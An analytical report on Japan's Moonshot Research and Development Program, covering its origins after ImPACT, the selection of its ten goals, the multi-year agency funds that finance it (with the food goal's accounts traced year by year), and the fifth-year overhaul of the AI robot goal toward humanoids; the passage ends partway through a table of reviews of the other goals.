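# Japan's Moonshot Research and Development Program: origins, goals and funding

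## How the program began and how its first goals were chosen

The Moonshot Research and Development Program is a Japanese government scheme that sets ambitious goals for society and pays for research towards them for up to ten years. Its ten goals include building a fault-tolerant quantum computer, developing robots that learn by themselves and controlling typhoons. The target date is 2050 for nine of the goals and 2040 for the other, which concerns health. The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI), a Cabinet Office body chaired by the prime minister, created the program in December 2018, and research began in fiscal 2020 (April 2020 to March 2021). The name recalls the Apollo program. According to the Cabinet Office's *About Moonshot Research and Development Program*, the government wants Japan to produce disruptive innovation through research on revolutionary concepts that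 do more than extend existing technology. Economists use "disruptive innovation" to mean innovation that creates a new market and in time displaces established firms and products.

### ImPACT and the decision of December 2018

Japan had already tried something similar twice. From fiscal 2009 to 2013, a program called FIRST gave leading researchers in thirty fields money they could spend flexibly over several years. Its successor, ImPACT, ran from fiscal 2013 to 2018. Drawing on the approach of DARPA, the US military's research agency, ImPACT chose program managers by open call and let each of them run a high-risk project largely at their own discretion.

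In the new program's founding document, *ムーンショット型研究開発制度の基本的考え方について（案）*, dated 20 December 2018, CSTI credits ImPACT's managers with several breakthroughs in a very short time. It also acknowledges complaints that some projects lacked the boldness and novelty that might lead to disruptive innovation, that not all of them had a high impact, and that the program had drawn in too few foreign researchers. Taro Aso, the finance minister and a member of CSTI, had been blunter that June, asking whether a 40 percent cut in the weight of a tire was really the kind of result that could be expected to lead to a paradigm shift. Tadamichi Koiwai, in *予算 1000億円投入 ムーンショット型研究開発制度発足*, reads the remark as a criticism of an ImPACT project on thin, tough polymers.

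Another, older grievance was that foreigners had put Japanese discoveries to use. The Cabinet Office gave two examples in its slides *ムーンショット型研究開発制度の創設* (2019). In 1987, Ishino, a researcher at Osaka University, described the repeated DNA sequences known as CRISPR, but the University of California and other groups developed the genome-editing technique based on them in 2012. Nishimori and colleagues at the Tokyo Institute of Technology published the theory of quantum annealing in 1998, and the Canadian company D-Wave had a quantum computer in 2011.

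Kazuhito Hashimoto, president of the National Institute for Materials Science and an expert member of CSTI, proposed a moonshot program to the council on 14 June 2018. He pointed to ambitious schemes in the United States, the European Union and China. According to the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) in *Japan Launches Two Globally Watched R&D Projects in Quest of True Innovation* (2020), he also cited the Chinese quantum communication satellite Micius. CSTI adopted the idea on 20 December 2018. The next day the cabinet approved 100 billion yen (roughly 940 million dollars) for it in a supplementary budget.

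The program therefore began a year before its international symposium of 17 and 18 December 2019, which some accounts give as its start. By the time of the symposium, held in Tokyo, the program had a founding document, a budget and two agencies to spend the money, but it did not yet have any goals.

### From 25 examples to six goals

A seven-member Visionary Council was responsible for proposing goals. Yoshimitsu Kobayashi, chairman of Mitsubishi Chemical Holdings, led it, and its members included two artists, the science fiction writer Taiyo Fujii, and Hiroaki Kitano, head of Sony Computer Science Laboratories. The council held four formal meetings between 29 March and 31 July 2019 and a private one in June. It heard from research bodies and companies, took suggestions from ministries, and received about 1,800 proposals from the public.

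Kitano did much to define what the group was looking for. At the first meeting, in *Moonshot Projectの本質は何か？* ("What is the essence of a moonshot project?"), he used the moon to distinguish three kinds of research: a moonshot goes there, a program on a priority area tries to understand it thoroughly, and exploratory basic research looks for interesting phenomena wherever they turn up. On this view, a moonshot is essentially an engineering project that concentrates resources on one clear and extremely ambitious aim. In a second paper, *２１世紀型ムーンショットのあり方*, Kitano added that a goal should be sharp enough to fit in a phrase and should be a commitment with milestones rather than a slogan. He also warned that while technology alone could achieve some goals, as with Apollo, others, such as cutting carbon dioxide emissions or clearing the sea of waste, would also require social change.

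The Visionary Council settled on three criteria for goals, which its *Moonshot Research and Development Program* (2019) gives in English as inspiring, imaginative and credible. An inspiring goal has a clear and urgent purpose, would have a strong impact on industry and society, and appeals to people in Japan and abroad. An imaginative goal aims to change how society works, and ordinary people must be able to picture the result. Credibility is the strictest criterion. Scientists must be able to argue that the goal is feasible, there must be more than one technical idea for reaching it, and someone must be able to check the progress.

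On 31 July 2019 the council put forward 25 examples of goals, with target dates from 2035 to 2060, in three areas: the ageing society, the global environment, and the frontiers of science and technology. Some were close to ordinary policy, such as fully automating construction work by 2040 or ending food loss by 2050. Others set numerical targets, such as cutting resource losses to a hundredth or the energy needed for a unit of computation to a thousandth. The list also included cyborg technology, human hibernation, terraforming, "holographic immortality" through avatars, and a system of AI and robots that would make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. The foreign press paid most attention to this last group. Nikkei's *Tokyo readies $1bn for cyborg and waste elimination research* led with cyborgs, waste and artificial hibernation.

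The December symposium tested a much shorter list. Participants discussed candidate goals in six of its sessions and matters common to all fields in a seventh. The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy attended, as did senior officials of the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the European Commission. Their presence mattered to the Japanese government, which had faulted ImPACT for its weak ties abroad.

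The decision took a week in January 2020, which explains why sources differ on the date. CSTI's expert members discussed the draft goals on 16 January. On 21 January the draft went to a meeting of ministers under Yoshihide Suga, then chief cabinet secretary. *ムーンショット型研究開発６目標決定 ヒトと同等の能力持つロボットなど* (Koiwai, 2020) reports that the goals were settled there, but the timeline in the Cabinet Office's *ムーンショット型研究開発制度について* treats that meeting as a progress report. CSTI formally decided Goals 1 to 6 on 23 January.

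The goals had changed a good deal since July. All six now had the same date, 2050. Most described a condition of society, whereas the July examples had named technologies. Cyborgs and avatars, for instance, became part of a goal of freeing people "from limitations of body, brain, space, and time". Waste and recycling became a goal of sustainable resource circulation, while food loss and farming in harmony with nature became one on the food supply. The wording no longer mentioned the Nobel Prize, but the AI robot goal still included a robot system that seeks scientific principles by itself. Hibernation and terraforming disappeared, as did the proposals on space and on mapping the sea floor.

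The specific numbers were moved from the goals to what the program calls targets, which are dated results under each goal, some for 2050 and some for 2030. Under Goal 1, one person should be able to operate ten or more avatars (robots or 3D images that stand in for a human being) on a single task by 2030, as fast and as precisely as one avatar. Under Goal 6, researchers should have built a quantum computer of a certain size and demonstrated effective error correction by the same year. An outsider could check whether either target had been met. Most of the goals themselves are harder to verify. Nobody could say exactly when a society had become free from the limits of space and time, for example, so the council has to rely almost entirely on the targets for the verifiable progress it demanded. Goal 6 is the exception, because an outsider could check whether a fault-tolerant quantum computer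 exists. It is also the goal closest to Kitano's idea of an engineering project.

### The ten goals and who runs them

Four more goals followed. The table takes the goals and agencies from JST's *Moonshot R&D Program Overview* (2025), and most of the dates from a chronology by the national agricultural research organisation, NARO (2022). The Cabinet Office's leaflet *Moonshot R&D Program Overview* (June 2024) already lists the tenth goal.

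| Goal | Short wording | Target year | Decided | Funding agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Freedom from the limits of body, brain, space and time | 2050 | January 2020 | JST |
| 2 | Very early prediction and prevention of disease | 2050 | January 2020 | JST |
| 3 | AI robots that learn and act by themselves alongside people | 2050 | January 2020 | JST |
| 4 | Sustainable resource circulation to restore the environment | 2050 | January 2020 | NEDO |
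| 5 | Sustainable global food supply from unused biological resources | 2050 | January 2020 | BRAIN |
| 6 | Fault-tolerant universal quantum computer | 2050 | January 2020 | JST |
| 7 | Overcoming major diseases, for a life free of health worries to 100 | 2040 | July 2020 | AMED |
| 8 | Control of weather, for safety from extreme wind and rain | 2050 | September 2021 | JST |
| 9 | Peace of mind and vitality | 2050 | September 2021 | JST |
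| 10 | Fusion energy in many uses | 2050 | By June 2024 | JST |

The founding document named only two funding agencies, JST and the New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO). A revision added the Japan Agency for Medical Research and Development (AMED) and the Bio-oriented Technology Research Advancement Institution (BRAIN), which is part of NARO. CSTI's *The basic approach for the Moonshot Research and Development Program* (2018) dates this revision to 27 February 2020. CSTI's draft of the revision also gave the government's Headquarters for Healthcare Policy the power to set its own goals. The headquarters has used that power once, for Goal 7.

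CSTI decides all the other goals and, according to the Cabinet Office's *ムーンショット型研究開発制度 ＣＳＴＩ５年目評価における付帯事項への対応について* (2026), also decides in the fifth year of research whether the work continues. The ministries in charge of the agencies write a research concept for each goal, setting out the fields to support. Each agency then appoints a Program Director for a goal and recruits Project Managers by open call to run the individual projects. The Program Director is responsible for all the projects under the goal and draws up the portfolio, the plan that sets which projects are supported and how much each receives. Ministries, industry and researchers also meet in a Strategy Promotion Council to discuss progress and try to coordinate the agencies. The minutes of its meeting of 13 March 2026, the Cabinet Office's *第１８回ムーンショット型研究開発制度に係る戦略推進会議* (2026), list a parliamentary vice-minister as chair and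 outside experts including two members of CSTI, a vice president of the trading house Sumitomo and the president of a pharmaceutical university.

The role of Program Director was a late addition. In the 2018 version, the agencies appointed managers directly, much as in ImPACT, and no single person was in charge of a whole goal.

### The argument over goals set by government

The Cabinet Office's *The Management of the Moonshot and new Policy-making in STI* (2019), a paper for the December symposium, sets out the government's case most fully. It starts from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the odds of success can be measured, and uncertainty, where they cannot. It argues that companies will take risks but their investors keep them away from uncertainty, so the state should pay first and private money can follow once the odds become clearer. The founding document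 had given a simpler reason, that the United States, Europe and China were already doing this on a far larger scale than Japan.

Looking back on FIRST and ImPACT, the Cabinet Office admitted that projects with a stronger mission "tended to hinder the free-minded and audacious imagination of researchers" and that ImPACT's stress on innovation had sometimes turned projects into mere bridges to corporate research. At the symposium, Takahiro Ueyama, an executive member of CSTI, called public money typically "risk averse", and Koichi Akaishi, the vice-minister for innovation policy, said that getting the program through government had been a moonshot in itself, according to Science|Business' *Japan looks to research moonshots to solve long-term structural problems* (2020).

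The official answer to these difficulties is the portfolio. A Program Director backs many different approaches to one goal, and evaluators judge them as a whole, so that one great success can make up for many failures. This is sensible, but it spreads risk only where projects can fail independently, and projects under one goal partly depend on the same advances. If nobody can make error correction work at scale, for example, every project on quantum computers will miss Goal 6. The Cabinet Office also wanted evaluators to consider everything a program produces, including new companies and unexpected discoveries, and not just whether it reaches its goal. Some outsiders agreed. Global Government Forum's *Japan sets out its goals in $1bn technological research programme* (2019) cites a view reported in *Nature* that a project might miss its goal and still succeed if it created a new community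 of researchers around a problem. Such a rule protects people who fail honestly, but it also makes it very hard for a program to fail, even though the council had asked for goals whose progress somebody could verify.

Kitano, a member of the Visionary Council, raised a more basic objection at its last meeting. He said that most moonshot projects stall 50 to 80 percent of the way to their goal, and that the breakthrough then comes from unrelated research that had seemed useless. He concluded that Japan should put at least as much money into research without fixed goals as into the moonshots (Cabinet Office, 2019). Keidanren, the main business federation, had made a related proposal in April that the government back open-ended "emergent" research alongside strategic projects.

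This argument had an effect. In December 2019 the cabinet approved 55 billion yen for a new Program to Support Emergent Research, which offers 700 to 1,000 younger researchers up to ten years of funding without a set target. The Moonshot program received 15 billion yen in the same supplementary budget. Kitano had asked for parity, but the new program got a little under half of Moonshot's total, which by then was 117 billion yen. Hashimoto, whose proposal had started the Moonshot program, told a forum in Tokyo that month that he welcomed criticism, but that Japan had to act on whatever looked promising and could not expect its science budget to rise sharply. Concern about direction from above has continued. Akira Muto, in *Japanese Science Policies and their Impacts on Scientific Research*, argues that a general shift to top-down and competitive funding has weakened the country's long-term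 research capacity.

Other critics accepted the idea of a moonshot but doubted the execution. Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, told the symposium that Japan should pick one or two things rather than go after everything, but CSTI chose six goals the next month. Astro Teller, who runs the moonshot laboratory X at Google's parent company Alphabet, said in a video message that most such projects fail, and that if money were the key someone would have succeeded already. He advised starting with 100 teams and cutting them to 30 or 40 after a year and to about 20 a year later. He added that admitting something is not working is "extra-uncomfortable for government". Anousheh Ansari, chief executive of the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs technology competitions, similarly suggested narrowing about 150 entries to between 10 and 15 over three to five years.

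The program is much narrower. In JST's 2025 overview, Goal 1 has seven projects and Goal 2 has five. Each project contains several research groups, so the comparison with Teller's teams is loose. But with so few projects, a Program Director who stops even one gives up a large part of the portfolio.

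## How the money works: the multi-year funds and the case of the food goal

A Moonshot project can run for years, but a Japanese budget normally covers a single fiscal year and lapses on 31 March. The government therefore pays the program's money in advance into funds at the four agencies, which can spend it over several years.

### Why the program uses funds

The legal basis for the multi-year funds is Article 27-2 of the 2008 act on science, technology and innovation, which the education ministry's reference papers on JST's fund reprint. It allows certain public agencies to hold a fund for research that they commission through open calls. The research must be especially advanced and urgent, and must either lay a foundation for Japan's future economy or aim at innovative technology. It must also run for several years and need its money secured in advance because of some special feature,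 such as yearly costs that are hard to predict.

Moonshot research fits the second condition well, because a Program Director may stop, merge or enlarge projects along the way. The agriculture ministry, which pays for the food goal (Goal 5), gave much the same reason in February 2020. Its rules, reprinted in NARO's report to the Diet on fiscal 2023, call for a fund with flexible spending so that ambitious research can proceed stably and efficiently. (The Diet is Japan's parliament.)

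Another advantage of the fund was that the government could set money aside before it knew what the research would be about. JST's rules for its fund took effect on 27 March 2019, four days before the end of the fiscal year and ten months before CSTI decided the first goals. Setting money aside this early stretches the reasoning behind the act, which concerns research with unpredictable yearly costs.

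An agency may keep idle money only in safe forms, such as government bonds, bank deposits and trusts that guarantee the principal, and any interest goes back into the fund. Interest has made little difference to Goal 5, whose fund earned less than half a million yen in fiscal 2023.

### From the ministry to the laboratory

After the Diet approves a budget, each responsible ministry pays a grant to its agency: the education ministry (MEXT) to JST, the economy ministry (METI) to NEDO, and the agriculture ministry (MAFF) to BRAIN. The agency puts the grant into its fund. The Program Director's portfolio sets each project's share of the available money, and the agency then signs research contracts with universities, companies and institutes and pays them.

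These contracts also cover overheads for administration and facilities, at 30 percent of direct research costs for universities, 20 percent for small companies and 10 percent for other companies. The agency's own running costs come out of the same fund. At BRAIN they were 55 million yen in fiscal 2023, about 2.4 percent of spending.

Official documents give several easily confused figures for a fund. The amount paid in is everything the state has put into the fund since it began. Spending is what has left the fund, and the balance is what remains. Part of the balance may already be committed, meaning the agency has promised it to researchers under signed contracts.

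NARO's notice of 21 May 2026 lists the "amount of the fund" at BRAIN as 12.82 billion yen, which is the total paid in. *新経済・財政再生計画改革工程表 2021に基づく四半期ごとの支出状況と基金残高等の公表* (2026), NARO's quarterly notice of spending and balances, reports that only 2.83 billion yen was left at the end of March. Treating the first figure as money in hand would overstate the balance more than fourfold.

### What the state has paid in

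Most of the money has come from supplementary budgets, which the Diet passes during the fiscal year in addition to the regular budget. The Cabinet Office lists four of them up to fiscal 2023.

| Fiscal year | Supplementary budget (billion yen) | Split by ministry |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 100.0 | |
| 2019 | 15.0 | |
| 2021 | 80.0 | |
| 2023 | 214.4 | MEXT 152.2; Cabinet Office 36.5; METI 23.7; MAFF 2.0 |

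The total is 409.4 billion yen, and more than half of it came in fiscal 2023. The government wanted the 2023 money for pilot tests and field tests, an initiative on dementia and other brain diseases, and the new fusion goal. The Cabinet Office's share almost certainly went to AMED. By AMED's figures, its Moonshot balance rose from 19.0 billion yen in March 2023 to 47.9 billion in March 2025, which fits a payment of 36.5 billion less two years of spending.

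After fiscal 2023 the picture is patchier:

- **Fiscal 2024:** BRAIN received another 2.0 billion yen between January and March 2025, according to NARO's quarterly notice of the same title for that period (2025).
- **Fiscal 2025:** The Cabinet Office's examples from the supplementary budget include no Moonshot item, but the document is only a selection. AMED's Moonshot balance rose from 47.2 billion yen at the end of June 2025 to 54.5 billion at the end of March 2026 even though AMED went on spending, so at least 8 billion yen of new money must have come in.
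- **Fiscal 2026:** BRAIN received 0.1 billion yen from the regular budget.
- **Fiscal 2027:** The agriculture ministry's budget request asks for 5.7 billion yen for Goal 5.

The next table gives the latest figures for each agency. A dash means that the agency's or ministry's notice does not include the figure.

| Agency | Paid in (billion yen) | Balance (billion yen) | Of which uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
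| JST (seven goals) | 315.5 (May 2025) | – | – |
| NEDO (Goal 4) | – | 23.8 (December 2025) | 10.4 |
| BRAIN (Goal 5) | 12.8 (May 2026) | 2.8 (March 2026) | – |
| AMED (Goal 7) | – | 54.5 (March 2026) | 43.4 |

JST's total comes from its notice of 2 May 2025, and NEDO's balance comes from METI's *新経済・財政再生計画改革工程表 2022・2023・2024 に基づく四半期ごとの支出状況と基金残高の公表*. Goal 5 is a small part of the program. JST has received an average of about 45 billion yen for each of its goals, three and a half times what BRAIN has received for Goal 5, its only goal.

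NEDO's fund had little money left for new work before the 2023 supplementary budget. At the end of June 2023 it held 11.4 billion yen, but METI put the uncommitted part at only 2.0 billion. By the end of March 2024 the balance was 30.3 billion yen, of which METI counted 24.2 billion as uncommitted. A year later NEDO had promised much of this to researchers, and METI put the uncommitted part at 9.6 billion yen.

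### One fund name, several schemes

JST, BRAIN and AMED all call their fund 革新的研究開発推進基金, roughly "fund for promoting innovative research and development". The name dates from the start of the Moonshot program, but AMED and JST now also use it for other schemes.

The difference is largest at AMED. In March 2026 there was about 527 billion yen in seven schemes under this name, and a tenth of it was for the Moonshot scheme. Another 329 billion yen was for supporting drug start-ups, and 118 billion was for two schemes covering vaccines, new types of drug and vaccine research centres. The Moonshot line may include some related work, since its official title is "Moonshot research and development, etc."

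In early 2026, the state granted JST's fund 32 billion yen for a second purpose, AI for Science, a scheme to build AI into scientific research. JST's quarterly notice of the same title (2026) shows the whole sum still unspent on 31 March. The 315.5 billion yen in the table, which JST published ten months earlier, does not include this grant. Adding up funds by name therefore overstates the money available for Moonshot.

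### The food goal's fund, year by year

BRAIN's fund serves only one goal, so its accounts show most clearly how the system works. The table draws on NARO's reports to the Diet for fiscal 2021 to 2023, its *令和6年度決算報告書* (accounts for fiscal 2024) and the quarterly notices. The spending figures for fiscal 2020 and 2025 are calculated from the change in the balance.

| Fiscal year | Paid in (million yen) | Spent (million yen) | Left on 31 March (million yen) |
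|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,000 | – | 5,000 |
| 2020 | 100 | about 360 | 4,743 |
| 2021 | 3,100 | 1,880 | 5,964 |
| 2022 | 160 | 2,020 | 4,113 |
| 2023 | 2,160 | 2,249 | 4,040 |
| 2024 | 2,100 | 1,773 | 4,382 |
| 2025 | 100 | about 1,650 | 2,834 |

The agriculture ministry made the first payment on 30 March 2020, the day before the fiscal year ended, and research began that December. Since then the yearly payments have ranged from 0.1 to 3.1 billion yen, while spending from fiscal 2021 onwards has stayed between about 1.65 and 2.25 billion. In that sense the fund does what the act intended, since researchers did not have to cut their work by nine-tenths in fiscal 2022, when the ministry paid in so little.

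But the fund has never held enough for five years, let alone ten. When research began it contained about 5 billion yen, which would have lasted less than three years at the later rate of spending. After that the work depended on top-ups that BRAIN could not count on. In its report on fiscal 2022, BRAIN expected to have 1.47 billion yen left by March 2024. It had 4.04 billion, mainly because the ministry paid in 2.0 billion from the supplementary budget in December 2023. The next forecast, 2.0 billion yen for March 2025, was also far too low, for the same reason.

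Slow spending also helped. BRAIN spent about 550 million yen less than planned in fiscal 2023 and 370 million less in fiscal 2024. NARO attributes most of the 2024 underspending to the progress of the research, which moved some costs into the following year. The unspent money, which would normally lapse under a yearly budget, stayed in the fund and made the next gap smaller.

Of the 12.82 billion yen paid in by May 2026, 12 billion came in four lump sums, each between December and March. The regular budget contributed only 100 to 160 million yen a year. The long-term research for Goal 5 has therefore depended on supplementary budgets, which the government draws up during the year, often in response to the economy, and which may not include it. It received no lump sum in fiscal 2020, 2022 or 2025.

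The choice of projects also depended partly on how much money the ministry had obtained for the fund, as is normal in a well-managed program. In fiscal 2021, BRAIN reviewed six projects that were still at the feasibility stage. It decided which to continue, reorganise or stop based on their likely contribution to the goal and the amount of money in the fund. The number of projects fell from ten to eight.

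By March 2026 the fund had 2.83 billion yen left, with another 0.1 billion to come from the fiscal 2026 budget. At the recent rate of spending, BRAIN would start fiscal 2027 with little more than a billion yen, not enough for a full year. Yet outside reviewers who assessed Goal 5 after about five years of work had asked for faster research and more effort to put results to use.

This background helps explain the ministry's request for 5.7 billion yen in fiscal 2027, 57 times the previous year's amount. Of this, 5.6 billion is for research projects and 0.1 billion is for running the program. At the average rate of spending since fiscal 2021, the research money would last about three years. If the government and the Diet approve the full request, it will be the largest payment the fund has received and the first large one from a regular budget. The finance ministry can still cut it.

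### Objections to funds, and the controls on them

The main objection to a multi-year fund is that it weakens parliament's control over spending. A ministry with an ordinary budget must ask the Diet for money every year. With a fund, the Diet votes once and then receives reports. Article 27-3 of the act requires each agency to report to its minister within six months of the end of the fiscal year, and the minister then passes the report to the Diet with an opinion.

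These reports arrive late. NARO's report on fiscal 2022 is dated 24 November 2023, almost eight months after that year ended. Less than four weeks later, the ministry paid 2.0 billion yen into the fund, which made the report's forecast obsolete. A member of the Diet who relied on the report would have had a poor idea of how much money the fund was about to hold.

The ministers' opinions are not an independent check either. The education minister, for example, pays JST's grant and sets its objectives. In his opinion on JST's Moonshot work in fiscal 2024, he found that JST had acted properly and with due regard for transparency and fairness. He cited its reports to the Strategy Promotion Council, its yearly evaluations, the selection of three managers for the fusion goal and its safe handling of the money. These points all concern procedure and don't show whether JST holds too much or too little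 money.

Another objection is that money can sit unused in a fund while other research lacks funding. Under a 2006 cabinet decision, agencies report the ratio of a fund's balance to the money its future work will need, and a ratio above 1 indicates a surplus. A minister can demand surplus money back at any time, and any money left when a fund closes returns to the treasury. BRAIN had a shortage at the end of fiscal 2023, with 4.04 billion yen in hand against a need of 4.64 billion, a ratio of 0.87.

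AMED's Moonshot scheme uses the same legal device but has far more money than it currently spends, while another goal has less than two years' money left. AMED paid researchers 1.2 billion yen in the first quarter of 2026 and 1.0 billion in the second. Even at the early 2025 rate of 1.5 billion a quarter, the balance of 54.5 billion yen would last about nine years. Four-fifths of that balance was uncommitted. Later stages of medical research, such as clinical trials, may cost much more than the early ones, and the dementia initiative may need part of the money. But if support for Goal 7 ends after ten years, around 2030, AMED will have to spend more than twice as fast or give money back.

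In December 2021 the government called for stronger checks on multi-year funds, including quarterly figures, in its reform schedule for the economy and public finances. According to AMED's notice for early 2025, agencies should publish spending and new commitments within about a month of the end of each quarter, and balances within about two months. This is much faster than the yearly reports to the Diet, so readers can follow changes in a fund almost as they happen.

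The quarterly figures are harder to use than they should be, though. AMED and METI show how much of a balance is uncommitted, but NARO gives only the balance. The figures also contain mistakes, such as METI's early 2024 entry of "3.958" million yen for NEDO's Moonshot spending, which was probably meant to be 3,958 million.

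## How projects are steered and reviewed: the case of the AI robot goal

Moonshot money can stay in a fund from one year to the next, so a weak project does not end when a budget lapses, and someone has to stop it. The Cabinet Office and three ministries set out who may do so, and when, in guidelines first issued in February 2020 and last revised on 22 August 2025.

### Who can stop what

Under the Cabinet Office guidelines, a Program Director divides the money by weighing each project's chance of success against its potential payoff, so the portfolio can include both long shots that could change a field and safer projects with smaller payoffs. An idea that looks promising but needs technical checking starts as a small feasibility study, and its budget then grows or shrinks with its progress. The director is supposed to keep revising the portfolio, moving money to projects that work and stopping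 those that do not. However, the bar for stopping a project is high, as the example in the guidelines is one with no prospect of producing any results.

The agency decides on the director's proposals. It must also publish how each review changed the portfolio, help researchers from a stopped project carry useful results elsewhere, and replace a director who is not doing the job.

Each agency arranges an outside evaluation in years 3 and 5, and again in years 8 and 10 if the work continues. The guidelines let each agency choose its own outside evaluators. In the other years it assesses itself. When CSTI makes its own decision on the whole goal in year 5, it considers progress and the prospects of success, but the guidelines set no pass mark.

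No goal has changed more in this process than Goal 3, on robots that learn and act by themselves alongside people.

### Eleven projects and their prototypes

Goal 3 began in December 2020 with four projects under Toshio Fukuda, a veteran robotics researcher. The fiscal 2021 supplementary budget funded an extra call for Project Managers, and the total rose to eleven projects. The Cabinet Office reported the results of the call in September 2022. JST's *令和7年度プログラム外部評価（中間評価）について（目標3）* lists what each project cost over the first five years, about 26.3 billion yen in total. More than a quarter of that, 7.5 billion yen, went to two projects on robots that would build bases on the moon or in other unexplored places.

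The work followed three lines, each with its own target for 2030. The first was a companion robot that at least 90 percent of people would feel at ease with when doing things together under set rules. The second was a robot that would search by itself for scientific principles or solutions to a particular problem. The third was a robot for places where people can hardly work, which would act by itself in particular situations under human supervision.

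Fukuda described prototypes in all three lines to CSTI's expert members on 24 April 2025, according to the Cabinet Office minutes. A humanoid called Dry-AIREC could help someone sit up in bed, estimating how the person's state was changing and adapting its movements and speech. It used a method that generates movements in real time from comparatively little training. In the laboratory line, researchers used AI to find a substance that strengthens plants and a better culture medium, with gains of 14 and 24 percent. At a mock lunar field run by Japan's space agency, robots that rearrange their own structure to suit the job showed they could set up solar panels. Fukuda also reported 416 papers and 41 patents.

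These results are respectable for five years, but they all came from controlled settings, and a robot that helps with one movement in bed is far from a lifelong companion.

### The agency asks for an overhaul

At the same hearing JST, the agency in charge, asked to rebuild the program. Hideo Nakajima, who heads its Moonshot department, said that Goal 3 was on course for its fifth-year milestones but that the research and the teams set up in 2020 needed a fundamental review. Generative AI had changed robotics within a few years, and foreign companies were investing heavily in humanoids. JST wanted to concentrate on robots that live alongside people, on Japanese problems such as the shortage of carers, and on fields where Japan could still compete. It proposed merging the science robots into the humanoid work and moving the moon robots to other programs.

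Fukuda was less alarmed. He said foreign humanoids such as Tesla's rarely touched people and were repeating what Honda's ASIMO had done years before, though he admitted that Japan had fallen behind in software over the past two or three years. Outside experts on the Strategy Promotion Council had been more pessimistic in March. They saw Japan as under attack from Nvidia, Tesla and China at once, and thought even its lead in factory robots was in doubt.

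Hiroaki Suga, a chemist and member of CSTI, asked whether the projects had produced anything together. Fukuda mentioned site visits and general meetings. Suga replied that he wanted to see new results from cooperation, not meetings. He had asked ChatGPT about Japan's position in robotics, and the answer was that Japan had strong hardware, poorly connected software and too few start-ups. Since every team was building both hardware and software, he thought pairing specialists in each would be more efficient. He called new teams essential for the next phase.

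The outside evaluators came to much the same conclusion in the autumn. Their overall rating in the JST evaluation was lukewarm, meaning that part of the path to the milestones was unclear or the expected results had not appeared. They praised individual technologies and Fukuda's energetic site visits, but found a gap between his concept of AI and robots evolving together and what the projects were doing. Most results still came from individual projects or researchers, and the evaluators judged the integration insufficient even for this early stage.

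### A new target for 2030

CSTI took its decision on 28 November 2025. In the Cabinet Office draft of its review, the council found steady progress in all three lines of Goal 3, a more favourable verdict than the evaluators', but was much less positive about the outlook. It noted that researchers, mainly in the United States and China, were connecting generative AI with sensory abilities to humanoid bodies, and that companies were already testing such robots for guard duty and stocktaking in factories and warehouses. CSTI concluded that the situation had changed greatly since it set the goal, and that Goal 3 should now concentrate on a general-purpose autonomous humanoid. It chose the human shape because people have designed tools, objects and buildings for human bodies.

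The council kept the three targets for 2050 unchanged but replaced the three for 2030 with two new ones. The first is to build a prototype humanoid that can finish a series of tasks in a particular workplace, such as a hospital or a factory, with some human help. It should cope with changes without seeming awkward in practice, and private investors should be willing to consider it. The second is to lay the technical foundations for a humanoid that can handle any situation.

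Goal 3 still formally includes robot scientists and robots for extreme environments by 2050, but no 2030 target is now a specific step toward either. The new wording is also harder to check, despite the Visionary Council's call for verifiable progress. The review removed Goal 3's only percentage. An outsider could have surveyed people to see whether 90 percent felt at ease with a robot, but "awkward in practice" has no threshold, and investors might take an interest for many reasons.

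The emphasis on investors is also in tension with the outside evaluation. The evaluators complained that some projects had concentrated on near-term products, when a Moonshot program should be doing deeper research for 2050. JST's answer is to do both, building the prototype for investors and doing foundational research for the longer term. That will be hard to sustain if money runs short, because a prototype is much easier to show to a review panel than foundational research.

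CSTI attached nine conditions. JST had to plan the renewal of the program, with a new call for projects in view, and draw up a portfolio to match the new targets. It had to set benchmarks for comparing its robots with others at home and abroad, and specify the technical level it expected in years 8 and 10. Other conditions concerned the route to practical use, joint work with the avatar researchers of Goal 1, international cooperation and training. CSTI also wanted younger researchers to take over as project leaders by the eighth-year evaluation.

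### New people, new projects

Yasuo Kuniyoshi, who directs an AI research centre at the University of Tokyo, replaced Fukuda as Program Director. His deputy, Fujita, had worked on Sony's robot dog AIBO. They opened a call for three types of project: integrated research on body and intelligence, specialised research in one field, and smaller studies of basic elements. The last two let Kuniyoshi add new ideas without paying for a whole robot each time, similar to how the guidelines intend small starts to work.

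JST chose 14 project managers from 53 applicants in May 2026, according to its *ムーンショット型研究開発事業（ムーンショット目標3）におけるプロジェクトマネージャーの決定について* (2026). At least 13 of the 14 had not managed a project in the first phase. There is some continuity, since Tetsuya Ogata's project at Waseda University, on a smart robot that stays with a person for life, has nearly the same name as Shigeki Sugano's earlier project there.

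The project descriptions on JST's Goal 3 page show that Kuniyoshi hopes to find an advantage partly in work on touch and force. A robot needs both to handle people safely, and it cannot easily learn them from pictures and text. Fumiya Iida's team at the University of Tokyo wants to cover a humanoid's whole body with touch sensors. Kuniharu Takei at Hokkaido University is making soft electronic skin for robot hands. Sho Sakaino at the University of Tsukuba combines AI models with fine control of force, so that a robot can work at human speed. Kenjiro Tadakuma's group in Osaka is designing hands and arms whose mechanics limit dangerous force even if the control software fails.

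Other projects put humanoids to work on building sites and farms. Kento Kawaharazuka at the University of Tokyo wants a robot that, by 2050, could do any physical job one might give a part-time worker. People would be able to teach it by guiding its limbs, by example or in words.

This is a sensible bet, because Japan cannot match American and Chinese spending on general robot AI, and JST argued in April 2025 that nobody had yet brought close physical contact and fine handwork to practical use. But the bet is still on humanoids, which Japan's richest competitors are also building.

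The Strategy Promotion Council approved the new plan on 14 July 2026. The draft decision had given JST until the end of the fiscal year, in March, to get this approval. The selection was still under way when the council met on 5 March, so JST gave a progress report in a five-minute slot, and nobody asked a question, according to the Cabinet Office minutes. The delay was reasonable for a program that was starting again, but the deadline was evidently not strictly enforced.

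Goal 3 also received extra money, which the Cabinet Office says will pay for new research themes, more prototypes and more AI researchers. Its July summary does not give the amount. The benchmarks will cover how general and adaptable a robot is and how well it uses its body, including force and touch. JST will survey research in Japan and abroad every year and compare technical levels through demonstrations in the main review years. The summary gives no figures for the levels the robots should reach.

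### The other goals

CSTI continued Goals 1, 2 and 6 on the same day as Goal 3, also with changed targets. It had continued Goals 4 and 5 in June 2024. The table shows what happened to the projects under each goal.

| Goal | Fifth-year decision | Projects stopped, merged or replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (avatars) | Continued, November 2025 | None; all seven managers stay |
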